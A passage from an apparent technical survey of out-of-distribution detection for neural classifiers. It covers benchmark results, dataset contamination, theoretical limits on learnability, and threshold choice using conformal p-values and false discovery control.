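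Some of the smaller gaps may only reflect variation between training runs. Across the three CIFAR-10 runs, the near-OOD results of nearest neighbours and the top probability had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the 2.6-point gap between them is reliable. GradNorm's far-OOD result varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. ImageNet-1K had only one run, so the 0.1-point gap between energy and the top probability on near-OOD images might not persist after retraining.

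Averages over datasets also hide large differences between them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the far-OOD results for the ImageNet ResNet-50 by dataset. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 63.7% on iNaturalist and 69.3% on OpenImage-O, but 89.8% on Textures, slightly higher than the energy score.

These AUROCs correspond to high error rates at a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. *AOE* (2026) lists an FPR95 of 48.2% for the top probability on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images and 31.7% on its far-OOD images. A user who wanted to catch 95% of the near-OOD images would therefore have to reject about half of the familiar ones, even though the AUROC is 88%. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images,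 the FPR95 is 51.5% for the top probability, 38.4% for energy and 62.9% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Results since 2023

The next table sets the best AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues reported beside strong results from 2026 on nearly the same test sets.

| Test | OpenOOD v1.5, 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 94.8%, outlier exposure | 95.0%, outlier exposure with PL-KD |
| CIFAR-10, far | 96.7%, LogitNorm | 96.7%, LogitNorm with PL-KD |
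| ImageNet-1K, near | 82.2%, ASH with AugMix | 94.7%, EVA02-L |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 96.1%, ASH with AugMix | 97.6%, EVA02-L |

The latest CIFAR-10 results come from *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026). Its method, PL-KD, trains a second network to reproduce the first network's ranking of every class, including the wrong ones. An image of a dog should also score fairly high for similar classes, while an outlier mistaken for a dog often doesn't. PL-KD raised the near-OOD AUROC of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from 87.5% to 91.9%. It barely improved the two training methods that already led in 2023, outlier exposure and LogitNorm, which constrains the length of the logit vector during training.

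Outlier exposure has some advantage on the benchmark's near-OOD images because its training outliers come from other ImageNet classes and resemble the Tiny ImageNet photographs in the test. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, Zhang and colleagues found that it scored 88.3% on near-OOD images but only 81.4% on far-OOD images, which look less like its training outliers.

On ImageNet, the results depended largely on the network. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 78.2% to 82.2%. The much higher figures for 2026 are averages of results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which used EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters and extensive pretraining. It reached 92.7% on SSB-hard, 96.7% on NINCO and 98.8% on OpenImage-O.

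Those figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, but a user could not identify the best one without the test outliers. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, so its training data probably included labeled images of many of the supposedly unknown classes. This overlap is less of a concern for the NINCO result because NINCO's images come from elsewhere.

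*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which refines the use of negative labels in a CLIP-based detector, reports a much lower AUROC than EVA02-L on NINCO (84.2% vs. 96.7%) but a higher one on Textures (96.7% vs. 94.1%). With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it reports 91.8% on CIFAR-100.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a much harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. Annotators examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. They kept the 655 for which they could agree on a specific label outside ImageNet, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". With EVA02-L, the best detector wrongly accepted 65.0% of these images as familiar, compared with 16.9% of NINCO's. ImageNet's annotators had mistaken every image in the set for a known class, so it represents the hardest unfamiliar images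 rather than typical ones.

Vision-language models did slightly better on this set when the negative labels suited it. With negative labels from WordNet, the eight models tested accepted 74.6% of the images on average. Using 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model, lowered this to 58.6%, and using the outliers' true names lowered it to 13.8%. The models can evidently tell most of these objects apart from the known classes, but only when given the right labels.

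### Known objects among the outliers

A test is unfair if its supposed outliers show objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues audited the outlier sets then commonly used with ImageNet and found that in some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Suppose half the images in an outlier set are actually familiar. A perfect detector, with its threshold set to keep 95% of familiar images, accepts 95% of that half and rejects all the true outliers, so its FPR95 is 47.5%. Its AUROC is 75%, the average of 100% for the true outliers and 50% for the familiar images, which it can't tell apart from other familiar images. A detector can score better only by rejecting objects it should accept, so the contamination can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores.

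Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much contamination affects current figures. With EVA02-L and the best detector for each dataset, FPR95 averaged 22.6% over 11 older outlier sets, including the Places and Textures images used in many of the ImageNet comparisons above. It was 12.2% on a pool of images from the same sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked for contamination. The pool mixes the datasets in different proportions, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

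### Learning to recognise the test dataset

In the ODIN paper, the detector was tuned on some images from an outlier dataset and tested on others from the same dataset. This keeps the detector from benefiting from memorising individual images, but it can still learn what that dataset looks like. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters. They fitted a score on half of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half, then fitted the same kind of score on the other outlier datasets and tested it on the same held-out half.

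The table gives mean AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The fitted scores differ in how much information they could use. VarRatio, in the first row, needs no tuning. It compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with how much the distances to all classes vary.

| What was fitted | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset unseen | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset unseen |
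|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

For ImageNet, most of the apparent gain from weighting all the features disappeared on an unseen dataset, and for CIFAR-100 the result was worse than with no fitting. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers, as many papers do, did not inflate the results on either benchmark. This supports Zhang and colleagues' procedure, at least for detectors with one setting.

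A little geometry explains the pattern. Let $\Delta_t$ be the offset of outlier dataset $t$ from the familiar data in feature space, after rescaling by the covariance, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between this offset and the average offset of the other outlier datasets. For a linear score, seeing the test dataset improves the separation by

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose house numbers lie 3 units from the familiar images, in a direction 60 degrees from that of the other outliers. A score fitted on house numbers separates them from the familiar images by 3 units, while a score fitted on the other outliers separates them by 1.5. Across 274 combinations of ImageNet network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured differences.

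Fitting a score on data from the test dataset tends to inflate its AUROC more when the score can use the identity of the classes. Lee and Kang fitted one score on the distances to all the classes in a fixed order and another on the same distances sorted from smallest to largest. Only the first can use the fact that a dataset lies close to a particular class. Including the test dataset in the fitting inflated AUROC by 8.3 points for the first score and 3.1 for the second on ImageNet, and by 16.8 and 6.8 points on CIFAR-100.

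Some of the early results are now in doubt. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of 2018, which used a separate set of layer weights for each outlier dataset, had an AUROC of 99.1% on house numbers with a CIFAR-10 classifier. When Zhang and colleagues ran a multi-layer version with separate validation outliers, it averaged 73.9% on far-OOD images, while the single-layer version averaged 89.7%. These averages cover four datasets, so they aren't directly comparable with the 99.1%, but the extra layers clearly no longer helped.

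### Changes of style

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by detecting that the outliers come from a different source. To remove this clue, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 31,807 outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected the same way as ImageNet-1K's. They excluded the known classes and any broader or narrower categories, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is known. They also excluded all living things, because ImageNet's categories for them overlap. Picking out classes and checking images by hand took them about 26 hours.

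They then compared these new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. A separate network measured how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet photograph. At similar distances, recent detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct reacted more strongly to a known object in an unusual style than to a new object in an ordinary photograph. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the photograph's rank among the ImageNet-OOD scores by 38.4% with ViM and 39.6% with ReAct.

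Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods were only slightly better than the top probability at detecting the new classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the newer methods' gains on older benchmarks to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The top probability is often low for these images, while the newer scores more often accept them. Accepting them is an improvement for finding new classes but a drawback for catching the classifier's mistakes.

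The newer EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD with its best detector. New classes can therefore be detected even when the source of the images is controlled, although EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much sensitivity to style hurts detectors in what they call full-spectrum detection. They added corrupted images, renditions and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet test. A good detector should accept all of these, but the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points, and that of the top probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, a training method that first sorts the classes into groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix with SHE, a score that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

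Many rejections in this test were no loss to the user, because the classifier would have mislabelled the images anyway. It labelled only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76% of the original set.

### How pretraining changes the ranking

OpenOOD's main tables cover only networks trained on the dataset in question. In their tests of GradPCA, Seleznova and colleagues paired such networks with pretrained ones of similar architecture and classification accuracy. The table gives mean AUROC.

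| Score | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 82.1% | 82.1% | 61.7% | 71.5% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 84.3% | 67.6% | 83.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.7% | 83.7% | 74.7% | 43.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 83.9% | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Kernel PCA | 95.4% | 87.7% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

On the pretrained networks, every method that uses distances or subspaces beat both output scores. On the CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, energy was level with Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, and on the ImageNet network trained the same way, it did far better than both. The paper recommends the distance and subspace methods in one sentence for networks without pretraining, but its results favour them on pretrained networks instead.

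A plausible reason is that pretraining on thousands of classes gives a network features for many objects outside the final task. The network then places a fox away from the dogs in feature space, where a distance-based score can detect it. A network trained only to separate 100 classes may have no feature that distinguishes foxes from dogs.

The pairs are only roughly matched, with a ResNetV2-50 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100 and networks of 101 and 50 layers for ImageNet. Most of the scores did worse on the pretrained ImageNet network, so pretraining did not make detection easier in general. Müller and Hein's results for 44 classifiers also show that the details of training can matter as much as the amount of data. Still, the comparison helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance does so poorly in OpenOOD's ImageNet results but so well in many later papers. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' hard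 images, some version of it was the best detector for six of eight classifiers, most of them pretrained on larger datasets.

### A test outside images

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested whether detectors developed for images also work in materials science. Its networks represent a crystal as a graph of atoms and predict a numerical property, such as refractive index or stiffness. Laboratories can use these predictions to choose which new materials to simulate or make, so they regularly need predictions for materials unlike those in the training data.

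The benchmark divides materials in 15 ways, for example into carbides and everything else, or by crystal symmetry. The larger group serves as training data and the smaller one as the outliers. Combining these splits with five properties and four network architectures gave 264 usable settings, and the researchers trained each network three times. They tested 15 detectors that work on a network's features, including nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis distance and the part of ViM that doesn't need logits. They could not use softmax and energy scores because these networks have no classes.

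No detector did much better than chance. The best, which uses the cosine similarity to the nearest training example, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%. Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance both averaged about 51%. The best detector exceeded an AUROC of 55% in only 13.5% of the settings.

Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on labelled examples of both groups to test whether the features contained the information needed to tell them apart. The classifiers averaged only 54.3%, although they separated the groups almost perfectly in a few settings. In most settings, a better detector using the same features would therefore not help much. This makes sense for networks that predict a number. Distance-based detectors rely on the clusters that form when an image classifier learns to separate its classes, but a network that predicts stiffness does not need to separate a carbide from an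 oxide if the two are equally stiff.

The result depends partly on how the benchmark defines an outlier. The networks made larger errors on the outliers than on familiar materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111, accepting the outliers would not have made the predictions worse. Where errors increased, distance- and density-based detectors worked better when the increase was larger. But when Yu and colleagues used the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold, even the best closed only 37% of the gap between withholding at random and withholding the worst predictions first.

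A good result on ImageNet is therefore little evidence that a detector will work on another kind of network. Before relying on a detector, a laboratory could leave a known group of materials out of training, then check whether the detector flags them and whether the network's predictions for them are worse.

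## What a classifier cannot reveal about unfamiliar inputs

The best detector depends on the network, the training data and the outliers. One reason is that no detector can, mathematically, be the best for all outliers without knowledge of them. Another is that training does not require the classifier to learn features beyond those that distinguish its own classes.

### No detector is best for every kind of outlier

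Suppose each input is a single number, and familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the outliers have mean 2 and the same variance, the best detector treats larger numbers as less familiar and has an AUROC of 92.1%. Its AUROC falls to 7.9% if the outliers have mean −2 instead. A detector that scores inputs by their closeness to zero reaches 85.5% in both cases. It is therefore safer when the outliers' mean is unknown, although a detector designed for either mean would do better in that case.

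Seleznova and colleagues call the general task ill-posed for this reason. They propose the narrower goal of flagging only inputs that the training distribution could not have produced. This goal does not depend on the outliers, but it can be too narrow. A Gaussian distribution can produce any number, so the detector in the example would never flag anything.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), study what an algorithm can achieve from familiar data alone. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own familiar data and outliers. They call OOD detection learnable if one algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable in every situation as the training data grow. This must hold whatever share of future inputs is OOD, because the training data contain no information about that share.

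If familiar inputs and outliers overlap, detection is usually not learnable. Suppose familiar inputs lie evenly between 0 and 2 and outliers evenly between 1 and 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either, and the better way to treat it depends on how common outliers are:

| Share of outliers | Error if the detector accepts 1 to 2 | Error if it rejects 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

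The training data look the same in both rows, so no algorithm can pick the better rule each time.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers. These results arise because different outliers can overlap different parts of the familiar data. In the Gaussian example, outliers centred at 2 and at −2 require opposite rankings, so no algorithm can reach an AUROC of 92.1% on both.

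Detection can fail even if familiar inputs and outliers never overlap. However many familiar inputs an algorithm has seen between 0 and 2, there are gaps between them, and outliers could lie in one of those gaps. Fang and colleagues proved that this failure is possible for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to detectors of any complexity and showed that it holds even if the amount of training data needed may differ from one distribution to another.

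Fang and colleagues show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard neural networks can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR images, so the result offers little practical assurance.

When only finitely many training distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if a more informative condition, called compatibility, holds. Compatibility requires the available detectors to include one that comes as close as desired to the lowest error on familiar inputs and, at the same time, to the lowest error on every kind of outlier that could accompany them. The example with overlapping intervals violates this condition because accepting everything avoids all errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything avoids all errors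 on outliers, but no single rule avoids both kinds of error.

Detection becomes much easier if outliers are guaranteed to lie more than a distance $\tau$ from the region of familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure then accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training sample, which is nearest-neighbour detection with $k = 1$. With samples at 0, 0.4 and 1 and $\tau = 0.5$, it accepts every number from −0.5 to 1.5. The procedure never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as samples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees without this gap if the distributions of familiar inputs and outliers do not overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have similar properties.

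There is plausibly a gap between far-OOD inputs and familiar ones. Fang and colleagues warn that near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. For most detectors, that is the feature space of a trained network, where very different images can map to the same point.

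### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's representation is unusual, and output-based detectors measure how certain the classifier is about which known label applies. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, which is the problem Li and colleagues start from in their 2025 position paper. Inputs from a different distribution often do have unusual representations or leave the classifier uncertain, but nothing in ordinary classifier training ensures this.

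In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

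Output scores have the same problem because the network computes its outputs from the features. Confidence can also be low because several known labels fit an image, even when the image is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, and when Li and colleagues used output scores to separate these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Unfamiliar images can also receive high confidence. Pictures of striped surfaces belong to no ImageNet class, but predictions for them were so confident that detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three outlier datasets, detection based on the top probability missed 66.5% of outliers at the usual threshold.

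### Splitting the error with an oracle

Li and colleagues tested how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the way a detector uses them. They took features from four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier to use them, giving it both familiar images and outliers. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no such outliers to learn from. They tested it on held-out images from the same datasets and attribute the remaining error to indistinguishable features.

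To measure the harm done by irrelevant features, they then applied principal component analysis to familiar images and outliers together and kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 75%, the distance with selected directions 88%, and the oracle 95%. Of the 25 points between the ordinary distance and a perfect score, indistinguishable features account for 5, irrelevant features for 13, and other causes for 7.

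In the experiments, selecting directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. A user could not make this selection without the outliers, because which directions are useful depends on the outliers. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detecting textures and iNaturalist plants much worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to reduce the influence of uninformative directions, but on the transformers they were either only slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

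Larger models reduced both kinds of error but eliminated neither. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5 points of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, meaning that no score computed from those features could remove it.

### The case against the remedies

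Combining a score based on features with one based on outputs should help if the two fail on different images. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised top probability. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and outputs, was inconsistent too. When outliers and familiar images have the same features, they also have the same logits, so a combined score cannot separate them.

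Outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, does change the features. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the photographs used as training outliers. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 points on blurred, noisy or differently sourced images of the known classes.

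That drawback may depend on the training procedure. Li and colleagues used outliers throughout 100 passes over the data. Hendrycks and colleagues instead took a finished classifier and briefly trained it on outliers, and its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. However, ordinary accuracy is a weaker test because it does not cover altered images.

Li and colleagues object to ensembles and Bayesian averaging because these methods measure doubt about which weights are correct, and more training data reduces that doubt. With unlimited familiar data, the doubt could disappear even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. They tested this by training a last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Gaussian to approximate the uncertainty in its weights. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and detection became worse, approaching that of a single set of weights.

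The experiment supports the argument for a linear layer on fixed features, where enough data determines the answer. Whole networks trained from different starting points can learn different features from the same data, so their disagreement may not shrink in the same way. The experiment did not test an ensemble of such networks.

An extra class for "anything else" addresses the right question directly, but it needs suitable examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

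### Why a density is not enough

Generative models avoid the classifier altogether, but Li and colleagues argue that they also measure the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, whether an input is OOD depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\,|\,\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A model of familiar data supplies only the denominator, so a more accurate model can be worse at detecting outliers. In a Gaussian example from Li and colleagues, familiar data have mean 0, outliers have mean 2, and the model's mean $\mu$ can vary. Setting $\mu = 0$ describes the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving $\mu$ towards minus infinity makes the description arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because the model's density then falls steadily as $x$ increases.

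The bad model does better only because these outliers lie to the right. On outliers with mean −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%. A poor fit is therefore no advantage in itself, and the example instead shows why the missing numerator matters.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fitted new ImageNet images steadily less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers an explanation. If outliers differ from familiar inputs mainly in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot, dividing by the variance suppresses the difference.

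The right level of detail is also a choice. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of ten breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. Someone trying to detect animals other than cats and dogs would want the model to ignore breed, but that choice cannot be learned from the data alone.

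In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik describe likelihood ratios as a principled method, not merely a repair for the failures of density. They unify the existing versions in a framework built on a proxy for the OOD data. For the Gaussian outliers at 2, the correct ratio gives the optimal 92.1%. The user still has to choose the proxy, and a badly chosen one can do worse than density alone.

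### How much depends on the oracle and the outliers

Li and colleagues call the remaining error "irreducible", which is too strong because their oracle is linear. Suppose familiar inputs have features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and outliers have features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear oracle does no better than chance here, so all of the error is attributed to indistinguishable features. A nearest-neighbour detector would separate the two groups almost perfectly using only familiar inputs. The 5 points left with the largest model are therefore an estimate of what a linear classifier can't separate, and a more flexible classifier might reduce them.

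The oracle's performance can also be inflated, because it learns from the same outlier dataset that supplies the test images and can use that dataset's style as a clue. Lee and Kang's experiments showed how much a fitted score can gain this way, so this advantage probably explains some of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle. The advantage should matter least for ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same kind of source as ImageNet's.

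Both estimates concern the features of the last layer. A photograph contains enough information to tell a dog from a cat, and earlier layers may preserve some of it. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a sign of this in vision-language models. Of their seven output-based detectors for these models, only GL-MCM compared individual image patches, as well as the whole image, with the class names. It was the best of the seven for four of the eight models. The researchers suggest that patches carry evidence that the vector for the whole image lacks.

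The failure on dogs is an extreme case, because distinguishing three classes requires far less varied features than distinguishing a thousand. The choice of outliers also matters, and it makes one of Li and colleagues' language results weaker than it looks. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, but those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data. Under the usual definition of semantic shift, accepting them was correct.

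Other evidence supports Li and colleagues' view that scale and better scores help only to a limited extent. On the especially hard set of mislabelled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, every combination of supervised network and detector accepted most of the outliers at the usual threshold. The networks included DINOv3-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. With that network, the best of 21 detectors was only 2.8 points ahead of the next.

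### Related findings and the value of an imperfect detector

Balachandran found a gap like the one between Li and colleagues' detectors and their oracle while auditing a detector for transformers. The detector switches off random sets of attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of an input, and records how the representation changes. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of outliers separated them from familiar inputs with an AUROC between 87% and 100%. No detector without such examples matched the classifier. In this case, the information needed to detect the outliers was mostly present, but it was hard to find without knowing the outliers in advance.

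In the same study, the detector's AUROC was only 32.6% on a collection of scanned documents with memos as the outliers. The model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. A plain Mahalanobis distance on the model's features did slightly better, at 93.7%. Other cases remained hard after the correction. For a newsgroup about Mac hardware, all the detectors scored between 51% and 60%, and even the classifier with labelled outliers reached only 88.2%.

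Li and colleagues' experiments show that a detector can fail badly even when nothing in the familiar data indicates that it will. Detectors may still be useful, because a score can correlate with unfamiliarity without measuring it directly. Li and colleagues also report that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. In their comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes, detected these classes much better than other networks of similar accuracy. This fits their explanation, because pretraining on these classes would have encouraged the networks to learn the missing features.

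One response to these limits is to change what detectors are used for. The 2025 position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues for using them to check a network while it is running. Seleznova and colleagues similarly count an input as effectively in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly. By that standard, the dogs classified as cats are still a serious failure. Rejecting an ambiguous ImageNet photograph is a smaller one, and it is not an error if the classifier would have mislabeled the photograph.

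## Using a detector: thresholds, false alarms and deliberate evasion

In most applications unfamiliar inputs are rare, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it does well on a benchmark. AUROC and FPR95 do not reflect this problem because they do not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30%. This means that at the usual threshold, which keeps 95% of familiar inputs, the detector misses 30% of OOD inputs. It catches 700 of them but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar inputs, so only 1.4% of its alarms are correct. An FPR95 of 30% is not unusually bad. Even EVA02-L with the best detectors averaged 21.2% when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested it on data other than their own hard set.

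A better detector hardly helps at this threshold. If it caught all 1,000 outliers, it would still raise 49,950 false alarms, so 2% of its alarms would be correct. But if outliers made up a tenth of the inputs, the original detector would catch 70,000 of them and flag 45,000 familiar inputs, so 61% of its alarms would be correct.

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more outliers. In the second column below, we assume that the detector still catches 200 outliers when it flags only 0.1% of familiar inputs.

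| | Usual threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 700 | 200 |
| Outliers missed | 300 | 800 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.4% | 16.7% |

The usual threshold catches 500 more outliers but causes 48,951 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing an outlier is more than about 98 times as bad as a false alarm. If outliers were ten times rarer, missing one would have to be more than about 980 times as bad.

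In general, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{false}}$ be the costs of a missed outlier and a false alarm. Flagging an input with score $s$ lowers the expected cost if

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(s)}{p_{\text{in}}(s)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If one input in a thousand is an outlier and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10. The system should flag only scores at least ten times as likely for an outlier as for a familiar input. Users seldom know $\pi$ or how outliers will score, but they can estimate the false-alarm rate from familiar data, so most statistical guarantees cover only false alarms.

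### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any OOD score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of $n$ familiar inputs kept out of training, called the calibration set:

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : S(x_i)\le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The twenty ID scores from the first worked example can serve as a calibration set. The two lowest are 0.40 and 0.61. An image that scores 0.52 has one calibration score below it, so its p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. An image that scores 0.30 has none below it, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A detector that flags p-values up to 0.05 flags only the second image.

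The earlier threshold of 0.61 flagged both. It rejected 5% of the twenty images, but it would reject 9.5% of new familiar images on average, because a new familiar image is equally likely to have any of the 21 possible ranks and is rejected if it has either of the lowest two. The conformal formula corrects for this difference.

If a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the probability that its p-value is at most $t$ is no more than $t$. This holds for any network and any score. This guarantee does not limit how many outliers the detector misses, since even random scores give valid p-values.

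The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a user has only one. With continuous scores, the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution. At a target of 5%, the rate's standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration inputs and 0.7 points with 1,000. A lower target requires more calibration inputs. Bates and colleagues point out that at a target of 1%, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 calibration inputs.

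They therefore also construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, which makes the detector less sensitive. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a simpler procedure for finding a single threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a stated probability.

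### Controlling the share of false alarms

Someone who must investigate every alarm may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, than about the share of familiar inputs that are flagged. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that reviews suspicious transactions by hand and may have to contact the customer.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. For example, with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7 and a target $\alpha$ of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three inputs.

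Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unusual calibration set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below the target on average. Other ways of combining the p-values fail, such as Fisher's test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers. At the usual setting, it should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but it does so 20.5% of the time with a large batch three times the size of the calibration set.

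To catch 700 of the 1,000 outliers among a million inputs with a false discovery rate of 10%, a detector could flag only about 78 of the 999,000 familiar inputs, or 0.008%. The calibration set must also be large enough to show that a score is this unusual. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, and the procedure flags nothing unless it can flag at least 9,990 inputs at once. Even if all 1,000 outliers had the lowest possible p-value, only about 1,000 familiar inputs would share it by chance, for a total of about 2,000.

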